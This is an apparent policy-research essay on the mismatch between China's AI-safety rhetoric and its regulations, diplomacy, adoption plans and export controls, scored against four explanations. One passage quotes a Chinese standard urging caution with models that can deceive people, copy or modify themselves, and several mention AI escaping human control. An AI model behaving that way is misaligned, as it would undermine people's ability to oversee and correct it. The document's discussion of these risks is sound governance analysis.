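China changed its negotiators more than its language about AI risk. Its diplomats in Geneva spoke of both risks and opportunities, and the 2026 dialogue covers "risks and benefits". In Shenzhen, Xi called for human control, repeating an idea from his 2023 Initiative. His 2024 assurance to Biden about nuclear weapons was narrower and more useful. Before the September talks, Asia Society called that assurance the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

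China remained less specific than the United States about the purpose of the talks, even after the lead agency in Beijing changed. In 2023 the White House cited the risks of advanced AI systems, while Beijing listed AI among other topics. In 2026 Bessent wanted to discuss testing systems before release, and the Chinese statement again left out such details.

The incident channel and the plan for regular rounds of talks are new. Trade officials were present when the Americans proposed the channel, so they can claim some credit. But the idea came from the Americans, and Xi and Trump approved it less than a week later. Worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks had also grown since Mythos appeared. Chinese diplomats might well have accepted the same offer under the same conditions.

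American aims had changed too. Before the New York talks, Nikkei reported that Washington wanted to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

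The trade channel could affect the talks more through its timing. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, so they have regular chances to discuss AI, but their meetings depend on the state of the trade relationship. If the truce expired in January 2027 and the two countries returned to raising tariffs, or if they fell out over a product such as soybeans, either government could cancel the next AI round along with the trade talks. The earlier Geneva channel lapsed after a change of president.

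## What could explain the mismatch between safety rhetoric and other goals?

China's leaders and diplomats say that AI must be safe and stay under human control. But the country's binding rules deal mostly with content, the government wants AI agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by 2030, and its diplomats avoid detailed commitments on dangerous models. Scholars of Chinese politics offer four main ways to explain such a mismatch:

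- Agency rivalry: ministries and regulators pursue their own mandates, and nobody makes the results consistent.
- A double aim: the top leaders want both safety and growth, and the agencies reflect that.
- Deliberate messaging: a coordinated state tells different audiences different things to gain influence.
- Learning: officials' views have changed, and old policies survive alongside new concerns.

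### Agency rivalry

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the theory of fragmented authoritarianism in a 1988 book on Chinese policymaking. Lieberthal restated it in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). Below the very top, he argued, a project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can command the others. Each has something close to a veto, so they bargain. The reforms of the 1980s made this bargaining more common. Leaders punished officials less for backing ideas that lost, so officials argued harder for their own. Many agencies and local governments also found money outside the central budget. Lieberthal thought that agencies affected what the leaders knew and how their policies turned out, though he did not think the leaders were helpless.

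In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, Mertha (2009) added people from outside the usual circle of policymakers. These "policy entrepreneurs" include journalists, activists and officials with a marginal role in a policy, and they often succeed by reframing an issue. For example, supporters of a dam near a 2,000-year-old irrigation system had presented it as economic development. Opponents reframed it as a question of cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a reason to step in.

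The scientists who campaigned for CnAISDA, as Singer and colleagues describe them, look much like Mertha's policy entrepreneurs. They presented AI as a possible threat to human survival, whereas most officials had treated it as a source of economic growth or unwelcome content.

Other scholars extended the theory to foreign policy. For *New Foreign Policy Actors in China*, Jakobson and Knox (2010) interviewed 71 people, including officials, military officers, researchers and business figures. They concluded that authority over foreign policy had become "fractured" and that the Foreign Ministry was one of many actors, not necessarily the most important. Agencies saw the national interest differently because they had different jobs at home and different contacts abroad.

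In *State Transformation and Chinese Foreign Policy*, the theoretical chapter of their book *Fractured China*, Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri (2021) argue that China's leaders mostly steer loosely, through broad goals. Other bodies can influence those goals, interpret them to suit themselves or even ignore them.

In an interview, CKGSB's *A Political Give and Take*, Jones gave the Belt and Road programme as an example. He said that no central guidelines defined the programme until 2015 and that provinces lobbied fiercely to have their projects included. A plan for about 65 countries, mostly in China's neighbourhood, became a global one. In an article on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, Hameiri and Jones argue that competition among Chinese agencies can have large unintended effects on global governance.

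Qiao-Franco and van Beek apply this kind of argument to AI. They find that the science and industry ministries generally favour lighter rules and the internet regulator stricter ones, and that each gains or loses influence as the government's priorities change. If they are right, China's position may be inconsistent simply because several agencies shape it. Diplomats promise safety, the regulator treats safety mainly as content control, and the economic planners push for faster adoption.

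However, the theory came from research on a narrow part of the state. Lieberthal sorted the core bureaucracy into six groups and admitted that the evidence came overwhelmingly from one of them, the economic agencies, because foreigners could interview people there. His contributors found much less bargaining in education, personnel and the military. He suggested that agencies bargain mainly when they compete for something tangible, such as money, and when the policy leaves them some freedom. The internet regulator is part of the propaganda bureaucracy, where the theory has been tested less, and Lieberthal's six groups did not include foreign affairs.

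Xi Jinping has also concentrated power since these scholars began their work. Jones replies that Xi uses the same tools as earlier leaders, such as slogans, coordinating groups, appointments and discipline, and is "just a very strong player of that game". In a review of *Fractured China*, Summers finds this plausible.

*The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim, 2021) examined the drive to combine military and civilian industry, a favourite project of Xi's. Xi has chaired a commission for it since 2017, but the planning commission, the state-company regulator and the armed forces still seemed to have different goals. Lim could not say whether the theory of fragmented authoritarianism still held. The leaders might have left some matters loose on purpose to encourage initiative.

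There is even less evidence on AI. Sheehan, who wrote one of the most detailed guides to the agencies, warns that turf wars are "really hard to understand from the outside" and that parts of his account are "(informed) speculation".

### A double aim at the top

The agencies may disagree because their leaders want several things at once. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, Xi told the World Internet Conference in 2015 that security guarantees development and that development is the purpose of security. Anyone who accepts this view will see no contradiction in promoting AI while warning about it. The two researchers call the resulting approach "prudent but accommodative".

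Singer and Sheehan explain how leaders who want both control and growth could produce policies that seem to contradict each other. They argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so the leaders were in a strong enough position to crack down on technology firms. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and ChatGPT showed that China was behind. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and regulators softened the rules on generative AI the next month.

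The pattern became harder to predict in early 2025, when the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy diverged for the first time since 2017. DeepSeek's success restored that confidence, but the economy was still weak, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in a year.

In this account, the internet regulator gains power when leaders want control, and the planning commission gains it when they want growth. The rivalry between the two agencies would be real, but it would result from what the leaders want.

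This explanation is weak because it fits almost anything. Most governments want technology to be safe and profitable, and officials can defend nearly any decision as serving one aim or the other. A regulator cannot use Xi's formula to decide whether to delay a promising model for another month of tests.

It is also hard to know whose aims a leader's text expresses. The offices of Party commissions draft much of what senior leaders read out, so a speech with calls for both safety and growth could reflect what Xi wants or a compromise between agencies that each added a paragraph.

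### Deliberate messaging

Other writers think the inconsistency is useful to China and at least partly intended. Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick make the general case in *Beyond Fragmentation*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. They propose the concept of "flexible authoritarianism", in which leaders set the strategy and let ministries, companies and the military carry it out as they see fit, within unwritten limits. They argue that apparent disorder is often a deliberate way to disorient rivals.

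Taylor and Garlick cite CEFC, among other evidence, to show that the limits exist. CEFC was a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. A state-owned company replaced it after its senior figures were accused of corruption and it failed to finance agreed investments. None of Taylor and Garlick's examples involve AI.

Basu treats China's AI diplomacy as a single effort. In this account, China sells technology and trains foreign officials to gain material power, and uses UN meetings to make its state-centred way of governing AI seem legitimate. Talk of safety would add to that legitimacy by making China look like a responsible leader while the United States is withdrawing from international bodies.

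In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville compares two documents and shows how differently foreign and Chinese readers might understand the same promise. One is the Chinese companies' December 2024 safety commitments, which appeared in both Chinese and English. American experts took them as a sign that Chinese developers shared their worries about catastrophic risks.

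Three months later, China released standards that told developers what to test. Each company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write sample questions that treat Taiwan's move to democracy as a threat to national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the commitments contributed to the standards.

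Colville warns foreigners not to assume that China means the same thing by "safety" as they do, but does not show that anyone planned the misunderstanding. It could have arisen without a plan, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Most governments also emphasise different things at home and abroad, so a difference in emphasis is weak evidence of a strategy.

It is hardest to prove that the mismatch is deliberate. If observers treat both consistent and inconsistent statements as signs of a strategy, no evidence could disprove their claim. Such a strategy would also require someone to coordinate it, and no public document shows anyone assigning Chinese agencies different lines on AI safety for different audiences.

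### Learning

People in China may also have changed their minds about AI, as many have elsewhere. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) traces how worry about extreme risks spread from scientists to officials. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory, and his co-authors warned that a self-improving AI could lead to catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. Gao had unusual access, as the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

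In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee wrote that AI should always be under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included almost the same words two years later. Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders' older phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable", mainly meant national security and China's control over its own technology.

Sheehan also points to the Third Plenum's 2024 call for oversight of AI safety. It appears in a passage on public security, close to disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered elsewhere in the document. He concludes from this placement that the Party was thinking of large-scale threats to the public. But an official explanation of the text mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and did not explicitly mention AI escaping control.

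Leaders' concerns about AI can change quickly. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that fear of mass unemployment has "shot up" over the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials.

If officials are learning, the mismatch may be a delay. They can mention a new worry in a speech within weeks, but regulators need much longer to agree on a test and make companies use it, and the old rules stay in force in the meantime. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that regulators built tools to control online information and have begun to use them on other problems, including companion chatbots and AI agents.

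However, officials can talk more about AI safety without being more worried about it. China had other reasons to attend the Bletchley summit and sign its declaration, above all a fear of being shut out of international rule-making. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear whether China's actions there showed genuine concern or "simply geopolitical maneuvering". The idea of a delay can also be used to excuse inaction indefinitely, unless its supporters say how long new worries should take to become binding rules.

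### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rivalry | China's position changes when another agency takes charge, and agencies dispute openly. | Different agencies take the same position on the same question. |
| Double aim | Single texts by top leaders ask for both safety and growth. | Leaders ask for only one, and agencies add the other. |
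| Deliberate messaging | The message depends on the audience, whichever agency is speaking. | Officials say the same things at home and abroad. |
| Learning | The message depends on the date, and later texts contain worries that earlier ones lack. | Early texts are as worried as later ones. |

These predictions are difficult to test separately because several things often change at once. When the internet regulator overtook the science ministry after early 2020, for example, policy could have become stricter because a stricter agency had taken over, or because officials had become worried about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A third explanation, following Singer and Sheehan, is that the leaders felt strong enough to tighten control.

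Comparing cases that differ in only one way can help test these explanations. To test for deliberate messaging, researchers could compare what an agency told Chinese companies with what it told foreign diplomats in the same month. To test for agency rivalry, they could compare what two agencies told similar foreign audiences in the same year. The best evidence of learning would be one agency's successive versions of the same document.

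Open disputes between agencies would be strong evidence of rivalry, but their absence proves little because Chinese officials rarely criticise another ministry in public. Two agencies could fight for months and then publish a text that shows no sign of the disagreement.

### How outsiders study a closed system

Researchers can rarely see Chinese officials make a decision, so they rely on indirect evidence. Delegation lists show which agencies the government thought should attend a meeting. Sheehan listed the Chinese participants in the 2024 Geneva talks in the same order as China's own summary. But protocol can determine that order, and a list does not show who wrote the delegation's instructions. Joint signatures on a rule show that the agencies agreed to it, but not which of them wrote it.

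Shared wording can show where an idea came from, especially if the phrase is unusual and the dates are clear, as with the phrase about human control. Even so, the science ministry's experts and Xi could both have taken that phrase from an earlier text or from the international debate. Set phrases that officials repeat out of loyalty are much weaker evidence.

Personnel moves are even harder to interpret. When an official from one agency goes to run another, the first agency may have won influence, the two may have struck a bargain, or the official may just have been qualified.

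Interviews can explain motives that documents leave out, but researchers can interview only some of the people involved. Of Jakobson and Knox's 71 interviewees, 19 were Party, government or military officials and 27 were researchers. Most spoke off the record, so readers cannot check what they said. In Lieberthal's time, some scholars could regularly interview officials up to vice-minister, but none had regular access to serving ministers or anyone above them. This may lead researchers to overstate agency rivalry, because interviewees below the top see plenty of bargaining but don't see much of what the leaders want.

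Jakobson and Knox concluded that nobody can credibly measure how much a particular person or agency influenced a decision by the Politburo Standing Committee. Researchers can still identify who is trying to influence the leaders and what those people and agencies want.

Technical talks with foreign governments also provide evidence. Sheehan argues that when officials say they take a risk "very seriously", a detailed discussion often shows whether they have thought about it and worked on safeguards. That would help to distinguish learning from messaging, because officials can recite a principle more easily than they can answer questions about a test.

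The positions China presents also depend on which officials it sends. Singer and Sheehan write that in Geneva the Americans brought some of their most technical people to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese delegation was more focused on foreign affairs and had other priorities. An American who concluded from those talks that China had no serious views on testing might have been judging only the diplomats' views.

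### How the explanations can combine

All four explanations could apply to the same policy. Suppose scientists persuade a senior leader that advanced AI could escape human control. The leader adds a warning to a speech that also calls for faster growth. The internet regulator then claims responsibility for the new risk, the industry ministry objects to the cost, and the Foreign Ministry quotes the warning at the UN without mentioning the dispute.

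Jones and Hameiri, like Taylor and Garlick, think that China's leaders set broad goals and leave others to work out the details. They disagree mainly about whether the leaders intend the resulting inconsistencies. One way to find out is to look at how the leaders respond when an inconsistency starts to harm China, as it did with CEFC. If they correct it quickly, they probably control the message, but if they leave it alone for years, they may be unable to fix it or may not think it matters much.

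Companies and the public complicate all four explanations. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* summarises research by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who argue that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help shape the limits on their own systems. These companies want to sell abroad, and customers' expectations and cultural norms also encourage them to moderate content. Some of the caution in Chinese AI may therefore come from businesses protecting their sales, whatever the agencies or leaders want.

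## Which explanation fits the record best?

The top leaders' pursuit of both security and development best explains most of the record. Xi Jinping has linked the two since at least 2015, and in a July 2026 speech on AI he again called for both, along with a larger role for China. Rivalry between agencies explains less, because the same ministry is often responsible for both conflicting positions. But the agencies' unequal powers help explain why only some of the leaders' aims become binding rules for companies.

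### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave the speech in Shanghai at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC), which he had never attended in person. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls it a rare speech on AI that addressed both China and the world. Xi had spoken about AI in more detail at Politburo study sessions, but outsiders saw only summaries of those remarks.

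Xi (2026), in *Full text*, made four "observations". In the first, on openness, he encouraged open-source AI and its use in every industry. In the second, he asked for AI that is "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that it always stays under human control. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The third was about respect for different civilisations. In the fourth, he recognised the "important role" of the United Nations and asked countries to bring their AI strategies, rules and standards closer together.

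Xi then presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as China's answer to the needs of developing countries. He promised them 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

Division among the agencies cannot be the whole cause of the mismatch. Xi himself asked for almost all of the aims involved, so the mismatch did not come only from agencies adding their own priorities. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability", so he does not seem to think the aims conflict.

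It can still determine what happens after the speech, when somebody has to provide money, staff and enforcement. The planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) each issued an action plan at the conference. The internet regulator (CAC) had its own initiative on AI agents, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's collection.

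The best counter-argument is that a leader's speech may be compiled from agencies' drafts. Parts of this one seem to list individual agencies' work. The NDRC leads the AI+ programme that Xi praised, MIIT works on technical standards, and China's weather service runs the warning system. If every agency supplied a paragraph, the speech could reflect their bargaining more than Xi's wishes.

Outsiders can check this only in part, because earlier texts are public but drafts and lists of drafters are not. The State Council's AI+ plan already included monitoring, early warning and emergency response in August 2025, so that line was not new, though the plan may have followed an earlier statement by Xi. The combination of aims goes back at least to Xi's 2018 letter to the first WAIC. Since then the lead on AI at home has passed from the science ministry (MOST) to the CAC, and the NDRC has gained influence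 over both. If the combination were a compromise between agencies, it should have changed as their power changed, but it has stayed basically the same.

Xi chose to deliver the speech himself, even if officials wrote every word of it. Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Wang Yi were at the conference events, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They oversee the CAC, MOST and the diplomats, so those agencies know which aims he has endorsed.

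The phrase "loss of control" does seem to be new. Arcesati writes that this was Xi's first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI. In January he had used the idea at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, adds that Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before WAIC. Both earlier audiences were Chinese, which counts against the theory that he keeps such warnings for foreigners. But Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share foreign researchers' main worry, that an advanced system might pursue goals its makers never intended.

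### Loss of control and political content

Chinese diplomats have stressed human control of AI since Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The CAC's binding rules on generative AI, issued three months earlier, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Because the two positions come from different agencies, they seem at first to support the agency rivalry explanation.

The division is less neat in the security requirements for generative AI that TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published in 2024. TC260 listed content that violates core socialist values among the main risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a passage in which TC260 also told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The CAC's own experts had therefore noticed the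 danger that the diplomats talk about.

They were much more exact about content. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, and an inspector can check whether it did. But the instruction to be cautious with models that might deceive people or copy themselves contains nothing an inspector can measure.

The agencies' mandates explain part of this. In 2021, MOST's experts called for human control in nonbinding norms, while the CAC was writing binding rules. If MOST had held the CAC's powers, China's first binding AI rules might have looked different. But no public document or interview shows the two agencies, or the Foreign Ministry, arguing about which risk should come first. The leadership has not published an order to put content first either, though Xi's warning that the Party must master the internet to stay in power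 left little doubt about the priority.

The learning explanation fits the order of events best. Lu writes that when Chinese models lagged behind foreign ones, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Their experts' warnings became longer and more detailed as the models improved. But the old priority, political control, has not faded. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, finds that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run.

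Deliberate messaging is a less convincing explanation here, because TC260 put its 2024 warning in a compliance manual for Chinese companies, where a warning meant only to impress foreigners would have been out of place.

### The United Nations and WAICO

In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating an international institution to govern AI. In its July 2025 action plan, it called the UN the "main channel", as Basu notes. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO the day China released that plan, and 29 countries founded it outside the UN system a year later.

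The Foreign Ministry is behind both positions. It released the action plan, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement. There is no sign of another agency forcing the organisation on reluctant diplomats. The premier's proposal and Xi's later support for it are clear evidence of a decision by China's top leaders.

Chinese officials say the two positions are compatible. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Xinhua, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement, which is more than a handful but far from every nation.

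Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. For example, the members could settle on a text about access to AI in Shanghai and propose it together in New York. When the UN works by consensus, China and the United States can each block a text they dislike. China has a better chance of setting the agenda in WAICO, which is new and does not include the United States.

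Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She won't be convinced that it is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins.

In the official English text of his speech, Xi was slightly less emphatic about the UN than his diplomats are, referring to its "important role" without calling it the main channel. This does not seem to be a downgrade, since Sun Xiaobo and Guo Jiakun, both of the Foreign Ministry, used the stronger phrase again in August and September. Perhaps the drafters did not want to call another organisation the main channel on the day Xi was celebrating WAICO.

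The double-aim explanation fits this case if it is broadened somewhat, because the two aims here are influence and legitimacy rather than safety and growth. The messaging explanation also fits quite well, since China gives up little by praising the UN, and the praise makes WAICO look less like a competitor. The learning explanation would fit if China had given up on the UN, but the UN was already setting up its own global dialogue on AI when the 29 countries signed.

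### Signing some summit texts and not others

China signed the main statements at the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits, but not the ministers' statement in Seoul. The subject of extreme risk cannot have been the obstacle, because in 2023 China accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks.

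The decisions are hard to connect to particular agencies. Official lists name no Chinese delegate in Seoul, so attributing the refusal to a different ministry is a guess.

The summits on military AI allow a better comparison, because arms control diplomats from the same ministry presumably dealt with the subject throughout. China still showed the same preference for general texts.

No public evidence shows that agencies disagreed over Seoul or that the leadership issued an instruction. China's exclusion from the leaders' session there may have mattered as much as the text.

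A government might sign general statements and avoid thresholds because it wanted credit for caring about safety without any obligations, or because it took the risks seriously but distrusted rules written mainly by American allies. The learning explanation predicts that China would become more willing to sign over time, but in 2024 it became less willing. Neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi summit has since given China a detailed safety text to accept or refuse.

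### Human control and rapid adoption

China has made very different progress on AI risk testing and AI adoption. In the 2023 Initiative, Xi called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 set numerical targets for adoption, with deadlines, and put the NDRC in charge of coordination.

There are no such targets for testing the most advanced models, and Asia Society found no agency clearly empowered to test them. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) reports that regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could use it. The CAC's power to keep a chatbot from the Chinese public is narrower.

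The gap was visible during WAIC. The Chinese company Moonshot announced a powerful new model, Kimi K3, to coincide with the event, and the timing seemed to DigiChina to be coordinated with the government's announcements. Xi called for early warning systems that same week, but no agency had a clear duty to test the model for dangerous abilities before the announcement.

The leadership set both goals, spreading AI and keeping it under human control. Li Qiang's State Council issued the AI+ plan, and Xi praised it in the same speech in which he demanded human control. But the leadership's support for both goals does not explain why only one came with a deadline.

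One possible explanation is the division among agencies. The NDRC already had planners and a large say over public money, whereas the people who can test models are scattered across universities, laboratories and institutes under several agencies. The reported competition to control CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network, is the closest the record comes to a dispute about who should do the testing. But nobody has shown that this competition stopped the leaders from choosing a tester.

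A simpler explanation is that Xi and Li care more about growth. Xi could have named a body to do the testing at any time since 2023. He created other bodies when he wanted them, including the Central Science and Technology Commission that year.

The gap could also be a delay. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules about what Chinese companies can publish. If that happens within a year or two, learning will look like a much better explanation than it does now. Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

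### "Overstretching" security and China's own controls

When Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, he repeated a long-standing complaint of Chinese diplomats about American limits on chips and other technology. China has meanwhile built up its own controls, and the table lists three from the year before his speech and the months after it.

| Date | Agency | Measure | Official basis |
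|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) | Export controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials | Risk that goods reach the wrong users; new American controls |
| 27 April 2026 | NDRC | Ban on a foreign takeover of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta wanted to buy | Security review of foreign investment |
| 16 October 2026 | MOFCOM and MOST | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | Preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control |

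The 2025 controls are the hardest to reconcile with Xi's words. Some of them applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, according to *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) by the law firm Mayer Brown, which compares their terms with those of similar American rules. A MOFCOM spokesman presented them partly as a response to controls that Washington had expanded on 29 September. China suspended them after trade talks in Malaysia but kept the legal framework, as Pillsbury, another law firm, notes. Beijing seems to have used the controls at least partly as a bargaining tool.

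In the Manus case, two agencies acted in turn. MOFCOM announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that the NDRC then banned the takeover in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

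Asia Society writes that the NDRC can step in when MOFCOM is handling a sensitive case. The office that reviews foreign investment belongs to the NDRC, so the case may have moved there because that office has the legal power to decide it, rather than because the two agencies were in a contest.

The October 2026 draft concerns AI most directly. MOFCOM and MOST keep a joint catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The new draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and would require licences for technology that helps find software flaws. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times'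 *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement. Registration covers selling technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users, and letting a foreign company take control of the technology's Chinese owner. The last category would include a takeover like that of Manus.

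The ministries left businesses considerable freedom. The draft covers installing a restricted model on servers abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a paid connection, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already released as open source is exempt, and new open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences. Nine days after the announcement, Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported, citing state media, that the two companies could take their models abroad.

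### Xi's words in a trade rule

MOFCOM defended the draft's new security controls with language from Xi's speech three months earlier, in which he had opposed overstretching security. The ministry's spokesperson repeated his descriptions of AI as a driver of shared prosperity and common security and of its "inherent and secondary" risks. The spokesperson also used his phrases in saying that the controls would prevent abuse and malicious use and ensure that AI was always under human control.

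The spokesperson also connected the controls to WAICO, promising "more convenience and support" for technology exports that its members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. If MOFCOM keeps that promise, joining WAICO will bring a practical advantage, and a trade rule will help a project that diplomats have led. Agencies with conflicting aims would be unlikely to produce such a rule.

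The record only partly shows who decided all this. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), states that the two ministries acted "with approval" (经批准). It does not name who gave the approval, but it evidently came from above the ministries.

There is less evidence of a dispute. MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, both closed and open-source, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). Reuters reported the talks ten days before Xi's speech, so officials were already discussing controls when he praised openness. By late July, MOFCOM was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (TechRepublic, 2026).

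Semafor pointed out that curbs could undermine China's claim to offer poorer countries open and affordable AI. The October exemptions protected much of that offer. They could be a compromise between agencies that wanted openness and others that wanted control, or a concession to the companies, which MOFCOM says it consulted. They could equally be what Xi wanted from the beginning.

Chinese officials can reply to the charge of hypocrisy that Xi objected to overstretching security, not to every control, and MOFCOM calls its list "precise and limited". That defence works better for the 2026 draft than for the 2025 rules on goods made abroad. It also depends on the word "overstretching", which nobody has defined, so Beijing and Washington can each call their own controls necessary and the other's excessive.

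The draft might also reflect a new fear about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes growing concern in Beijing about them. Trivium China gives the example of a Chinese company openly releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which foreigners could use to attack China, or to attack a third country that would then blame Beijing. Arcesati could not tell in July whether officials were more worried about dangerous AI or about losing Chinese know-how. The list published in October contains technologies that fit both motives.

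### Does Washington do the same?

American policy is inconsistent in similar ways, although Congress, courts and elections give the United States very different institutions.

- **Safety and speed:** Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that winning the AI race came first and that worries about safety were a hindrance, as Basu recounts. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order for classified tests of advanced models' hacking skills. Companies are encouraged, but not required, to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.
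- **Testing:** In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the government's main AI testing centre after four days. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time, according to Asia Society.
- **Export controls:** In January 2026 Washington reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China while Congress discussed restricting remote access to advanced chips. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls these mixed signals. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to new Anthropic models, and by early July it had lifted the controls.
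- **International bodies:** The Trump administration planned to counter Chinese influence in such bodies, but it also left several of them, including two that deal with online freedom and cyber skills.

The comparison with the United States weakens any explanation that applies only to China. Both governments want the benefits of a technology they fear, and both have to act before they have settled who should test it. The theory that Beijing contradicts itself deliberately to confuse rivals needs evidence beyond the contradictions, since few people would explain Washington's contradictions that way.

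China and the United States still differ in two ways. First, American policy changed partly because a new president took office, whereas Xi has led China throughout the period. Second, Wasil and Durgin found experts in both countries worrying about loss of control, but only the Chinese material treated speech against the ruling party as a security risk. The Party's wish to stay in power explains this second difference, while agency rivalry and economic pressure do not.

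### Scores

In the table, "strong" means an explanation fits a case better than most of the others do. "Some" means the facts are compatible with it but also with others, and "weak" means the facts favour a different explanation. The scores are judgements about public evidence. Access to internal files would probably raise the scores for agency rivalry most, because ministries hide their disputes more carefully than leaders hide their aims.

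| Tension | Public evidence of a dispute or decision | Agency rivalry | Double aim | Deliberate messaging | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control abroad, political content at home | Neither | Some | Some | Weak | Strong |
| UN leadership and WAICO | Decision at the top | Weak | Strong, if influence counts as an aim | Some | Weak |
| Signing some summit texts only | Neither | Cannot be tested | Some | Some | Weak |
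| Human control and rapid adoption | Decision at the top on both goals; reported competition over CnAISDA | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Opposing "overstretching" while controlling technology | Approval from above for the 2026 draft; no known dispute | Weak | Strong | Some | Some |
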